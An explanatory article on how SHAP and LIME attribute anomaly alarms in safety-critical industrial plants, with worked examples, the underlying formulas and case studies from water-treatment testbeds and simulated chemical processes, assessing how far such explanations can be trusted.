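# SHAP and LIME explanations of anomaly alarms in safety-critical infrastructure, and how far they can be trusted

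## What an alarm is and what an explanation of it could mean

Operators of waterworks, power stations, railways and chemical plants can train machine-learning models to detect signs of trouble in the constant stream of measurements these systems produce. Such a model, called an anomaly detector, learns what normal operation looks like and flags data that depart from it. It usually outputs a single number and raises an alarm when that number is high enough, without giving a reason. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) and LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) are general-purpose methods for supplying a reason afterwards. They give each of a model's inputs a score, called an attribution, for how much it contributed to a particular output. For a plant, the result is a ranked list of sensors and devices, which an operator may well treat as a list of places to look. Its usefulness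 for that purpose depends on the kind of detector and on what the operator wants to know.

### Plants, control loops and safety

The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, describes industrial control as a set of loops. A sensor measures a physical property, such as the level in a tank. A controller compares the measurement with a target value, called the set point, and computes a command. An actuator, such as a valve, pump or circuit breaker, carries out the command. In a closed loop, the outcome feeds back into the next measurement, so a falling tank level opens the inlet valve and a rising level closes it.

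This feedback is a large part of why alarms are hard to interpret. A controller that works well keeps its measurement near the set point during a disturbance, so the sign of trouble appears in the actuator's position instead. A false reading from one sensor can also make healthy equipment elsewhere behave strangely.

A plant is safety-critical when its failure can injure people or do serious damage to property or the environment. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cyber security agencies, use "safety" in this physical sense in their joint guidance, whose examples include dams, wastewater treatment and road traffic control. NIST regards human oversight as essential in most safety-critical operations, so the alarm normally goes to a person. The two agencies warn that if that person cannot see why the model produced the alarm, troubleshooting becomes harder and recovery takes longer.

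### Three kinds of detector

The detectors in most of the research on industrial alarms work by prediction. Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024), in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, trained neural networks of this type for industrial control systems (ICS). At each time step the network receives the last 50 values of every sensor and actuator and predicts the next value of each. The gap between the predicted and the observed value is the reconstruction error. Squaring the errors and averaging them over all N variables gives the anomaly score:

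score = (1/N) × Σ (observed value − predicted value)²

Suppose a small plant has three sensors with prediction errors of 0.1, 0.2 and 2.0 on a common scale. The squared errors are 0.01, 0.04 and 4.0. Their mean, the anomaly score, is 1.35, and the third sensor contributes almost 99% of it. Anyone can rank the sensors by error, so a detector of this kind has a crude explanation built in. But it predicts each sensor's value using the readings of all the others, so a large error at a pump may come from a misleading reading at a tank.

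A similar type of model reconstructs the data it has just received instead of forecasting the next step, but its score has the same form. Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning* that this choice affects what the model learns, since reconstruction favours relations between sensors within the same period, while forecasting favours sensors that change before others do.

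The score triggers an alarm when it exceeds a threshold, which someone has to choose. Fung and colleagues held back a fifth of the normal data from training, ran each network on it, and set the threshold at the 99.95th percentile of the scores, so that one in 2,000 of the held-back time steps exceeds it. In a plant that records once a second, that is about 43 seconds of false alarm a day, provided live operation resembles the held-back data. Two simpler statistical detectors caught very few anomalies at the same percentile, so the researchers lowered it to the 99.5th for them, which allows ten times as many false alarms on normal data. Whether an alarm occurs therefore depends on how many false alarms someone decided to tolerate, as well as on the state of the plant.

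Isolation forests, which Liu and colleagues introduced, involve no prediction at all. The underlying idea is that unusual points are easy to separate from the rest. *RIFT* (2026) sets out the procedure: draw a random sample of the data, pick a variable at random, pick a random split value within its range, divide the sample in two, and repeat on each part until every point stands alone or the tree reaches a maximum depth. The number of splits on the way to a point is its path length. After building many such trees, the algorithm averages the path lengths and converts the average into a score, in the form that *Hybrid Autoencoder-Isolation Forest approach for time series anomaly detection* (2026) applies to operating data from a particle accelerator:

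score = 2^(−average path length / c(n))

Here c(n) is the expected path length for a sample of n points, about 10.2 for a sample of 256. A point with that average path length scores 0.5, and one that the trees isolate after four splits scores about 0.76. Users often set the threshold so that an assumed share of the data falls above it. The score does not break down into one error per sensor, as a prediction model's does, so the operator gets less information from the forest and an added method such as SHAP can contribute more. The forest also does not explicitly model how the variables of a process depend on one another, according to *An unsupervised kernel norm monitoring for fault detection* (2026), a study of solar power systems.

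Classifiers, unlike the other detectors, need labelled examples of faults. Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes*, applied SHAP to a neural network that assigns each stretch of data to one of a set of known faults. For a disturbance in the temperature of a reactor's cooling water, which the network recognised with 99% accuracy, the highest-ranking inputs were the reactor temperature, the cooling-water valve and the temperature of the water leaving the reactor. These inputs are sensible, but they explain why the network chose this fault label, whereas an explanation of an anomaly score concerns departure from normal operation in general. Fung and colleagues rejected classifiers for detecting attacks because training one would require diverse attacks on many different components. Even where labels exist, the classes are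 uneven in size, so dos Santos, Rocha and Krohling (2025), in *Combining SHAP and Causal Analysis for Interpretable Fault Detection in Industrial Processes*, generated synthetic examples of the rarer class before training their classifier.

### Four questions about one alarm

An operator who asks "why did this alarm go off?" may want to know which inputs moved the score, which readings are abnormal, which component failed or was tampered with, or what action would help. In an easy case, such as a single broken sensor that affects nothing else, naming the sensor answers nearly all of these questions. In a plant under automatic control, the answers often differ.

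In fault 5 of the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant used as a standard test, the cooling water entering the condenser suddenly becomes warmer than usual. *Fault Detection and Identification using Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) describes what happens next. The control system compensates by increasing the flow of cooling water. After about ten hours, all 41 measurements are back at their usual values, and only the cooling-water flow is still abnormal.

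At that point only the flow reading is abnormal, but more than one input may have raised the score. If the detector has learned that high flow goes with a high temperature in the next vessel, a high flow with an ordinary temperature breaks that pattern, and the combination raises the score. The fault is in the water supply, and it cannot appear in any ranking of the inputs because no instrument in the plant measures the supply's temperature. The operator should investigate the supply and leave the valve alone, because returning the flow to its usual value would remove cooling that the condenser now needs. An engineer who knows what the control loop is for can infer from the high flow that the water is warm, but that knowledge comes from outside the data.

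Published evaluations do not always distinguish between these answers. *Root-KGD* (2024) examines a similar fault in the same simulated plant, a change in the temperature of the reactor's cooling water. Since no variable records the inlet temperature, it treats the flow of cooling water as the "root cause variable". By that convention, a method succeeds when it names the valve that is correcting the problem. This may still help by sending the operator to the right part of the plant, but it is a weaker result than "root cause" suggests.

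A detector also does not have to represent the plant's physical structure in order to work. The one that Ammar Khodja and colleagues built assigns a weight to every link between two variables, and researchers have often read such weights as a map of the process. The team compared them with 22 pairs of variables that are connected by control loops, material flows or thermodynamics. None of the ten strongest learned links was among the 22, whereas four of the ten strongest plain correlations were. The detector still separated faulty from normal data moderately well, with an average score of 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These weights are not SHAP or LIME scores, but the result matters for both methods because even a perfectly accurate explanation of this detector would not show how a fault spreads through the plant.

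### Faithfulness, stability and localisation accuracy

Faithfulness is how well an attribution describes what the detector responds to. Stability is how little the attribution changes when someone recomputes it, or when the input changes slightly. Localisation accuracy is how often the attribution ranks the faulty or manipulated component near the top.

An attribution can be faithful to the detector and still miss where the anomaly began. Fung and colleagues examined a staged attack on a water treatment testbed in which the attackers raised the reading of a sensor that monitors the purified water, causing the reverse-osmosis stage to shut down. The sensor's own prediction error was too small to set off the alarm, which came more than 100 seconds later, once the plant had reacted and the total error had grown. A faithful attribution for that alarm has to give weight to the readings that drifted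 in response, so it may rank the falsified sensor low.

An explanation can also locate a faulty sensor without being faithful to the detector. A program that ignores the detector and lists the readings furthest from their averages will find a crudely falsified sensor, even if the detector raised the alarm on other grounds. Stability is easier to achieve than localisation or faithfulness, because a fixed list of sensors printed under every alarm is perfectly stable, though useless. A faithful attribution can be unstable when small changes in the readings cause large changes in the detector's score. An isolation forest, for example, splits its variables at sharp values, so a reading that moves slightly across a split can change the score abruptly, and a faithful attribution changes with it.

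*Exathlon* (Jacob, Song and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark built on data from a computing cluster, scores explanations separately for conciseness, consistency and accuracy. Its labels also distinguish the period when the root cause was active from the later period when its effects continued, which is useful for any plant where disturbances spread.

Fung and colleagues use two measures of localisation. Top-k accuracy is the share of cases in which the manipulated component appears among the first k entries of the list. AvgRank is the component's position in the list divided by the number of variables, averaged over all cases. An AvgRank of 0.2 means that the component is, on average, a fifth of the way down the list, or about tenth place in a plant with 51 sensors and actuators. Both measures require knowing which component was manipulated.

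### Why the test cases come from testbeds and simulators

That knowledge is seldom available at a working plant. Serious faults and attacks are infrequent, and one attack may tell a researcher little about the next. Owners are often reluctant to share their records because they worry about safety and privacy. Even a plant that did share its records could not label them with confidence, because "faults or attacks can only be assumed at best" (Goh, Adepu and colleagues, 2017, *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment*). Researchers therefore cause faults and attacks themselves and record what they did.

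Goh and colleagues recorded attacks at SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), a working small-scale plant in Singapore that treats five gallons of water a minute in six stages. They logged 51 sensors and actuators every second for 11 days, seven of normal running and four with attacks. In one attack, they made a tank-level sensor read too high for seven minutes. The controller kept a pump running while the real level fell below its low mark, which in time could have emptied the tank and damaged the pumps. Goh and colleagues count 36 attacks, while iTrust, the centre that runs the plant, lists 41 on its data page, *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*. Fung and colleagues test on 32, which they divide into 43 manipulations of single components. Results reported on SWaT may therefore be based on different sets of attacks.

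WADI (Water Distribution) extends the same installation with reservoirs and consumer tanks. According to iTrust's *Water Distribution (WaDi)*, the original recording covers 123 sensors and actuators over 16 days, with 15 attacks in the last two days. In 2019 the centre released a new version that leaves out some periods when the plant was unstable, so it also matters which version of WADI a study used.

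The Tennessee Eastman process is a simulation that Downs and Vogel published in 1993 as a realistic model of a chemical plant with a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a compressor and a stripper. The usual version has 52 variables (41 measurements and 11 settings that the controllers adjust) and 20 faults, which range from a sudden loss of feed to a sticking valve. Specialists widely regard three of the faults as undetectable, and many studies leave them out. The extended data that Ammar Khodja and colleagues use contain 500 simulated 48-hour runs for each fault, and the fault always begins eight hours into the run. Fung and colleagues modified the simulator to falsify one sensor or actuator at a time, and obtained 89 usable cases. A simulator gives the exact time and place of every disturbance, which a test of localisation needs. Real plants also have noisy sensors, missing data and more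 complicated changes of operating conditions.

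## How SHAP and LIME explain an anomaly score

SHAP and LIME both explain an anomaly score by changing some of the readings behind an alarm, running the detector on the altered readings, and converting the changes in the score into one number per input. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME and tried it on text and image classifiers. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP. Neither method was designed for alarms in a plant, and anyone who applies one to an anomaly score has to make several choices that can change the explanation.

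### A detector with two inputs

Consider a detector that watches one valve and one flow meter. It has learned from normal data that the flow equals ten times the valve opening, and its anomaly score is the squared departure from that rule:

score = (flow − 10 × valve opening)²

In normal operation the valve is half open (0.5) and the flow is 5, so the score is 0. Then an alarm occurs with the valve at 0.9 and the flow at 3. The rule predicts a flow of 9, so the score is (3 − 9)² = 36. To divide these 36 points between the two inputs, SHAP also uses the scores of two mixed observations, in which one reading has its alarm value and the other has its normal value.

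| Valve opening | Flow | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (normal) | 5 (normal) | 0 |
| 0.9 (alarm) | 5 (normal) | 16 |
| 0.5 (normal) | 3 (alarm) | 4 |
| 0.9 (alarm) | 3 (alarm) | 36 |

If the valve reading changes first, it raises the score from 0 to 16, and the flow reading then adds 20 to bring it to 36. If the flow changes first, it adds 4 and the valve adds 32. SHAP averages each reading's contribution over the two orders, so the valve gets (16 + 32) / 2 = 24 and the flow gets (20 + 4) / 2 = 12.

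The valve receives 24 of the score, twice the flow's 12. These values describe how this detector's score depends on the two readings. The readings, and therefore the values, would be the same if the valve reported a false position, the flow meter read low, or something blocked the pipe.

### The Shapley formula

The rule for averaging over orders comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its players. For a detector with M inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

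φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have their alarm values and the others have normal values. The first bracket is the share of all orders of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i. The second bracket is the change in the score when input i is added to S. With two inputs, both shares are one half, which gives the averages above.

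The Shapley values of all the inputs add up to the alarm's score minus the score under normal values, a property Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. An operator can therefore read each value as a part of that difference, in the units of the score. If a score is the sum of two parts, an input's Shapley value for the whole score is the sum of its Shapley values for the parts.

The normal values come from background data, a set of reference observations usually taken from the training data. A single reference observation, such as valve 0.5 and flow 5, is called a baseline. With many observations, the software computes v(S) by filling the inputs outside S from each observation in turn, running the detector each time, and averaging the scores.

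### Kernel SHAP

The formula requires a score for every combination of inputs. A plant with 51 sensors and actuators has 2⁵¹ combinations, or about two million billion. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP avoids most of this work by sampling combinations and fitting a regression to them.

It represents each sampled combination as a row of ones and zeros, with a one for each input at its alarm value and a zero for each input at its background value. It builds the corresponding mixed observations, runs the detector on them, and records the average score beside the row. Then it fits a linear model that predicts the score from the ones and zeros, giving a row with k ones the weight

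weight = (M − 1) / [ C(M, k) × k × (M − k) ]

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k inputs out of M. With this weighting, the coefficients of the linear model are the Shapley values, exactly so if the sample covers every combination and approximately otherwise.

The rows with all zeros and all ones have infinite weight, which in practice forces the linear model to reproduce the baseline score and the alarm score exactly. In the valve example, the two coefficients must therefore add up to 36. The two mixed rows have equal weight. A valve coefficient of 16 would fit one of them exactly. A flow coefficient of 4 would fit the other, which would make the valve's coefficient 32. Least squares gives the valve the midpoint, 24.

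The weighting is highest for combinations in which very few or nearly all of the inputs have their alarm values. In a plant with 51 inputs, the 51 combinations with one input at its alarm value together carry 13 times the total weight of all the combinations with 25 inputs at their alarm values.

Sampling reduces the number of times the detector has to run, but the number can still be large. Takeishi and Kawahara (2020), in *On Anomaly Interpretation via Shapley Values*, followed the recommendation in Lundberg and Lee's software to draw 2M + 2,048 combinations, where M is the number of inputs. For 51 inputs that is 2,150 combinations, and with 200 background observations the detector has to run 430,000 times to explain one alarm. Because the sample is random, a second run on the same alarm can give somewhat different values.

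### TreeSHAP

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) replaces sampling with an exact calculation for models made of decision trees. To find v(S) for one tree, the algorithm works down from the top. Where the tree splits on an input in S, the algorithm follows the branch that matches the observation's value. Where it splits on an input outside S, the algorithm follows both branches and weights each by the share of training observations that went that way. v(S) is the weighted average of the values at the leaves it reaches. Because the algorithm uses the training counts stored in the tree, it doesn't need a separate set of background data.

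Lundberg and colleagues illustrate SHAP with a decision tree that gives a patient a disease risk of 80 for having both fever and cough, and 0 otherwise. The training cases are split evenly among the four combinations of symptoms, so the average output is 20. Learning that a patient has a fever raises the expected output to 40, and learning that they also have a cough raises it to 80. Each symptom adds 20 if it is considered first and 40 if it is considered second, so its SHAP value is the average, 30. The two SHAP values and the starting 20 add up to the tree's output of 80.

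Repeating this walk for every set S would still take exponential time. TreeSHAP goes through the tree once and records, on each branch, the share of sets that would have reached that point. It keeps a separate record for each set size, because the Shapley weights depend on size. If the path splits on the same input twice, the algorithm removes the first entry before adding the new one. At each leaf, it combines the shares with the leaf's value and updates the SHAP value of every input on the path. The running time grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth, instead of doubling with every added input. Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10 with 100 inputs in 0.08 seconds.

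The SHAP values for an ensemble are the sums of the values for its trees. In an isolation forest, path lengths add up across the trees, but the anomaly score is a nonlinear function of the average path length. TreeSHAP's exact values therefore apply to the path length rather than the score. They add up to a difference in the number of splits, and a negative value means that a reading made the observation easier to isolate and so more anomalous. An engineer who reads the values as shares of the 0-to-1 score will get both the units and the sign wrong.

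### LIME

LIME looks for a simple model g that imitates the detector f in the neighbourhood of one observation x. Ribeiro and colleagues write the objective as

explanation = the g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

L measures how badly g matches f, with nearby points counting for more, and Ω penalises complexity, for instance by limiting g to a few inputs. When g is linear, the mismatch is

L = Σ π(z) × [ f(z) − g(z) ]², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

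where each z is an altered copy of the observation, D is its distance from the original, and σ is the kernel width, which determines how quickly the weight falls with distance.

LIME first makes a few thousand altered copies of the input by deleting words from a text, greying out patches of an image, or drawing random values for numerical readings. It runs the detector on every copy and weights each copy by its closeness to the original. It then selects a fixed number of inputs using the lasso, a type of regression that shrinks weak coefficients to zero, and fits a weighted linear model to those inputs alone. The coefficients of this model are the attributions. With 5,000 copies and a random forest of 1,000 trees, the procedure took Ribeiro and colleagues under three seconds on a laptop.

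If the copies are spread evenly around the alarm in the valve example, the linear fit has a slope of +120 for the valve opening and −12 for the flow. The opening runs from 0 to 1 and the flow from 0 to 10, so on a common scale the two slopes are equal in size and opposite in sign. LIME therefore gives the two inputs equal weight, whereas SHAP put the valve well ahead. The results differ because SHAP divides the difference between the normal score and the alarm score between the inputs, while LIME's slopes describe how small changes from the plant's current state would affect the score. Opening the valve further would raise it, and more flow would lower it.

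The two methods are still closely related. LIME can also work with ones and zeros, as it does for text, and Lundberg and Lee show that Kernel SHAP is then the same regression with different weights. Only the Shapley weighting guarantees that the constant and coefficients add up to the detector's score. If LIME used the four rows of the table and weighted them equally, its coefficients would also be 24 and 12, but its constant would be −4, so the explanation would put the alarm's score at 32 instead of the detector's 36.

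The kernel width can change the result a great deal. Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) report in *S-LIME* that the software for tabular data sets it to 0.75 "with no further explanation". They varied it while explaining a random forest that classifies wines. At a width of 0.1, almost all the weight fell on the original observation, and every coefficient was zero. Raising the width from 0.75 to 100 changed how the inputs ranked. For the two wines they plotted, the linear model never accounted for more than 60% of the variation in the forest's output. Ribeiro and colleagues had already warned that if a model is strongly curved even close to the observation, it may have no faithful linear explanation, and they suggest measuring the fit and showing it to the user.

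The original LIME paper used the method to examine a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. This was a finding about the classifier, and the researchers could confirm it by looking at the training data.

### Which output to explain

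The two-input detector has one score, but a detector that predicts 51 variables has 51 predictions and 51 errors as well as a score. Standard SHAP and LIME software is designed for models with a single output. Researchers have dealt with this mismatch in several ways.

The most direct approach is to explain the total reconstruction error, since an alarm is raised when that total crosses the threshold. *Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection* (2019) argues that a variable's own error need not equal its contribution to the total, because its reading also affects the reconstruction of other variables. *Utilizing XAI technique to improve autoencoder based model* (2021) applies Kernel SHAP to the total error of an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. The study used records of computer network traffic and chose 30 inputs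 for a smaller detector based on the SHAP values.

In *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP*, Antwarg, Miller and colleagues (2019) also used SHAP to explain the total error. In most cases, the inputs with the highest SHAP values also had the highest raw errors, which made the team more confident in SHAP. They still preferred to explain several high-error variables one at a time, because this links each large error to the inputs that most affected it.

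The method ranks the variables by reconstruction error and keeps the top ones until they account for a chosen share of the total. The team settled on 80% by trial and error. For each shortlisted variable, Kernel SHAP explains the autoencoder's rebuilt value in terms of all the other inputs. Inputs that pushed the rebuilt value away from the measured one count as contributing to the anomaly, and inputs that pushed it closer count as offsetting it. The user sees a table with one row per shortlisted variable. Each row requires its own SHAP run, so computing time rises with the share of the error that the user wants to explain.

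In the valve example, the shortlist would contain only the flow, with a predicted value of 9 and a measured value of 3. The prediction rose from 5 at the baseline to 9 at the alarm, entirely because of the valve, so SHAP gives the valve 4 and the flow 0. These values are in units of flow and explain why the detector predicted such a high flow. The table lists the flow as the variable with the error and the valve as the reason for the high prediction. Someone who saw only the SHAP values would overlook the flow.

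Antwarg and colleagues tested the method on artificial data in which one variable was always the sum of two others. They altered a value in 5,000 records and counted an explanation as correct if it named all three variables. All but seven explanations passed, and those seven passed once the team enlarged the background set. The test confirms that the method recovers the relations an autoencoder uses. It does not check whether the method can identify which of the three variables was altered, as an operator looking for a faulty sensor would want.

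They also compared SHAP with LIME in the same procedure. When they replaced a variable with random noise before training, SHAP ranked the noise lower than LIME did, on both credit card and network data. In another test, they replaced the variables named in an explanation with their average values, which should lower the anomaly score if the explanation is right. For credit card fraud, the mean score fell from 0.0252 to 0.0173 with SHAP's variables, to 0.0189 with LIME's, and to 0.0181 with randomly chosen ones, so LIME did slightly worse than chance. On the network data, the same replacement raised the score whichever method chose the variables, though SHAP's choices raised it least. Average values can evidently form a combination that is itself abnormal, and substituting the autoencoder's reconstructed values worked better on this data.

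Explaining only the variable with the largest error takes the least computation, because it needs a single run. Fung and colleagues did this when they adapted SHAP and LIME to industrial control systems. The explanation's usefulness depends on whether that variable is informative. If the variable is normal but an anomalous reading from a related variable distorted its prediction, the explanation may point to that reading, or it may spread the attribution over every reading the detector used.

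### What counts as normal

SHAP needs background values to stand in for the inputs it treats as absent, and choosing them takes more care for anomalies than for ordinary predictions. Antwarg and colleagues took 200 observations from the dataset "without any constraints or considerations" and named the choice of background as a problem for further study. Using a different but equally normal background can even reverse which input SHAP attributes the anomaly to.

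Takeishi and Kawahara object to fixed background values because a good substitute depends on the alarm and on which readings stay in place. In the table above, the score is 16 when the valve is at 0.9 and the flow is at its normal 5, although each value is ordinary on its own. The combination breaks the rule, so part of what SHAP distributes comes from a state that SHAP created.

Their alternative is to give the absent inputs whatever nearby values make the anomaly score lowest. If the valve stays at 0.9, changing the flow to 9 brings the score to 0, and if the flow stays at 3, changing the valve to 0.3 does the same. Only the two alarm readings together produce 36, so each receives 18. This split fits the situation better than 24 and 12, since either reading could be correct and only their combination is abnormal.

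Lundberg and Lee's original definition would also give 18 each if the normal data follow the rule exactly. It averages over the values that the absent inputs usually take given the known ones, and a valve at 0.9 normally goes with a flow of 9. Kernel SHAP is usually run without that conditioning, as if the inputs were independent, but valves and flows in a working plant are related. Estimating the conditional average is hard in general, and Takeishi and Kawahara consider it unrealistic for anomalies because the training data contain little that resembles them. In full, their own method requires a search for the lowest score for every combination of inputs. They reduce this to one search per input plus one more and approximate the rest from those results, which they describe as quick for 100 to 500 inputs.

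A less radical remedy is to choose background data that suit the alarm. In *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data*, Noorchenarboo and Grolinger (2025) select a few training observations that resemble the anomaly, with more weight on the inputs that matter most to the model. Across five datasets and ten types of model, this reduced the variability of the explanations by about 38% on average, though that doesn't show that they reflect the model more faithfully.

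### Sensors, time steps and processes

Most industrial detectors analyze a window of recent sensor readings. A window of 50 time steps from 50 sensors contains 2,500 inputs, and SHAP or LIME scores each one, which produces more scores than an operator can use. The estimates are also poor, because the recommended sample for Kernel SHAP is then 7,048 combinations, fewer than three per input. A common solution is to calculate all the scores anyway and add them up for each sensor.

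Franco de la Peña, Perales Gómez and Fernández Maimó (2025), in *ShaTS*, group the inputs before calculating anything. A group enters or leaves as a unit, so the software replaces a sensor's whole history at once. Ordinary SHAP can replace a single reading in the middle of a series and create a jump that the sensor never recorded. The groups can follow three schemes:

- by time, with one group for all the readings taken at the same moment, to show when the abnormal behaviour began or ended;
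- by device, with one group for the full history of each sensor or actuator;
- by process, with one group for all the devices in the same stage of the plant.

The team tested this on SWaT, the water treatment testbed. Each window covered 44 active devices over ten seconds. Valves and pumps with several states needed more than one column each, so each window had 69 columns and 690 inputs. Grouping the inputs by moment gave ten groups, grouping by device gave 44, and grouping by process gave six. Six groups have only 64 combinations, few enough to evaluate them all.

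Of the 21 attacks the detector caught, ShaTS ranked the right device first in 14 and identified the right process in 19. Kernel SHAP, with scores added up afterwards, did so in 6 and 8. In an attack on a chemical sensor in the reverse-osmosis stage, ShaTS gave that sensor 91.7% of the total importance, whereas Kernel SHAP gave it 17.8% and ranked another sensor slightly higher. In an attack on an ultrafiltration valve, neither method ranked the right device first, but ShaTS assigned 70.8% of the importance to the correct process, which a maintenance crew could act on even without knowing which valve was attacked.

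The experiment gives limited evidence about other detectors because the model was a classifier trained on labelled attacks, and the researchers split each block of 1,000 time steps between training and testing, so parts of the same attack could appear in both. The comparison was also uneven, because Kernel SHAP had about five sampled combinations for each value it had to estimate (3,428 for 690 inputs), while ShaTS had at least 20. Some of Kernel SHAP's errors may come from too small a sample, although needing fewer samples is a practical advantage of grouping.

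That advantage is clearest in the running times. SWaT records once a second, so the team treated one second per window as the limit for live use. They varied the number of combinations from 500 to 8,000 and the background set from 10 to 320 observations. ShaTS stayed under a second in most settings. Kernel SHAP exceeded the limit more often and ran out of memory in the largest setting. When the team lengthened the window from 2 to 60 time steps, the time for ShaTS hardly changed, because it always scored 44 devices. Kernel SHAP soon passed one second, because each extra time step added 69 inputs.

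## Case reports from water, power and transport systems

In most published applications of SHAP and LIME to industrial alarms, a team trains a detector on recorded data, explains some of its outputs, and checks whether the explanations make sense. Such work is still uncommon. *Explainable hybrid intrusion detection for SCADA/ICS* (2026), a review of research on attacks against industrial control systems, reports that only two of ten recent detection studies explicitly used explanation methods. These demonstrations can reveal a good deal about a detector and its data, including problems the researchers did not remark on, but much less about how often an operator could rely on the explanations.

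### Attacks on a water treatment plant

SWaT, the small treatment plant in Singapore, is the usual setting. For WaXAI (2024), Mathuros, Venugopalan and Adepu trained two detectors on SWaT data and attached four explanation methods. DeepSVDD is a neural network that maps normal observations close to a central point and scores a new observation by its distance from that point. ECOD estimates how rare such an extreme value is for each variable separately, then adds up the results. Together the detectors caught 40 of the 41 attacks, according to *Detecting/Explaining Industrial Hacks* in Communications of the ACM. ECOD caught more than DeepSVDD but also raised more false alarms.

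The team applied SHAP, LIME and accumulated local effects to both detectors. Accumulated local effects averages how a model's output changes as one input moves through its range. The fourth method, integrated gradients, works only with the neural network because it adds up a model's gradients along a path from a baseline to the observation.

How much SHAP and LIME can add depends on the detector. ECOD's score is essentially a sum with one term per variable. For such a score, SHAP returns each variable's term minus that term's average over the background data, so an operator could read nearly the same ranking of variables from the detector itself. The scores from DeepSVDD and isolation forests don't split into one term per variable, so an operator can't read a ranking from them in the same way.

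Mathuros and colleagues also measured how effective the explanation methods were, which many case reports do not do. The University of Bristol, where the team worked, presents these measurements as insight into which methods best aid human understanding. Supporting that claim would require tests with people.

*Unveiling anomalies in industrial control systems* (Oswal, Shinde and Murli, 2025) discusses individual explanations in more detail. Its detector is an autoencoder that rebuilds 12 seconds of readings from all 51 sensors and actuators, and it caught 31 of the 41 attacks. Kernel SHAP divided the reconstruction error among the 612 inputs (12 × 51), using 100 typical normal windows as background data, and the team averaged the results for each device. A separate clustering step decided which errors were unusual enough to raise an alarm, so SHAP explained the size of the error but not that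 decision. One explanation took about 40 seconds on a powerful graphics processor, during which the plant records 40 new sets of readings.

One attack changed the reading of AIT-202, a chemical sensor in the pretreatment stage, from above 7.05 to 6, which shut down pump P-203. AIT-202 had the highest mean SHAP value, nearly 14 times that of P-203, which ranked second. The other attack interfered with an ultraviolet unit, a chemical sensor and a pump across two stages, and SHAP ranked these three devices highest.

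Both explanations match the plant's record of the attacks. The second is more impressive because it identified three devices in two stages. The first is an easy case, since one reading jumps to a wrong value and the sensor's raw reconstruction error would probably have identified it too. Oswal and colleagues do not compare the SHAP rankings with the raw errors, and they give no rankings for the other 29 attacks they detected. They mention favourable comments from specialists but do not say how many took part or what they did with the explanations, and they leave studies of operators to future work.

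*ASTRO* (Yar, Lail and Shah, 2026) describes a classifier trained on labelled attacks and uses a single attack on the same plant as its example. The classifier combines a graph of the plant's devices with a network that processes sequences, and it outputs the probability that a window of ten time steps contains an attack. In the SHAP plot for one attack window, the targeted level sensors and the pumps connected to them ranked highest, and the researchers concluded that the model had "correctly localized the attack". A LIME plot for the same window attributed the alarm to a flow rate above a threshold while the matching valve stayed open.

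Yar and colleagues present the two plots as complementary, but an operator would start with level sensors and pumps if following one and with a flow meter and a valve if following the other. The paper does not identify the attack, so a reader cannot check either ranking against the plant's records.

The researchers also compute the smallest change in the readings that would make the classifier output "normal", and offer it as a way to return the plant to a safe state. The calculation guarantees only that the change would silence the alarm. If an attacker makes a tank-level sensor read too high, for example, the calculated change may be to lower the level of a tank that is already nearly empty.

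Explanations can also be useful without identifying a faulty device. In *Explainable AI for Process-Aware Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, Kenmogne and Mocanu (2024) studied attacks that disturb the physical process while following the communication network's rules, so systems that look for suspicious messages miss them. Kenmogne's later work, *An Explainable AI Framework for Process-Aware Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, applied SHAP and LIME to a simulated industrial process and to SWaT. The explanations identified variables that influenced an alert and revealed security-pattern violations that detectors built from the plant's specifications had missed.

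Engineers could turn such patterns into new rules, which need less computation and are easier to understand than a neural network. They would first have to check each pattern against the plant's design, because a detector can learn a coincidence in its training data as easily as a physical constraint, and SHAP and LIME display both in the same way.

### Generator labels computed from the inputs

In a study of diesel generators, the SHAP explanations mainly reflect how the researchers labelled the data. Niyonkuru, Atemkeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Performance and Fairness in Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection*, used 8,479 records from generators that power mobile phone stations in Cameroon. The records contain fuel levels, hour-meter readings and figures derived from them, such as running time per day. The team trained ten types of classifier to separate normal records from three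 kinds of anomaly, and used SHAP to find which inputs determined the predicted class. Running time per day was the most influential input overall, and daily fuel consumption was among the leading inputs almost as often.

The team did not take its labels from inspections or repairs. It computed them with three rules, which mark a record as abnormal if it shows

- fuel consumption with no running time;
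- more than 24 hours of running time per day;
- more fuel consumption than the limit for that generator or site.

Running time, fuel consumption and the generator's maximum daily consumption are also inputs to the classifiers, so a classifier can score almost perfectly by learning the rules. The results fit this explanation. On the data from all sites, the six ensembles of decision trees, which are well suited to reproducing thresholds, reached 97% to 99% accuracy, compared with 87% to 90% for the other four types of classifier.

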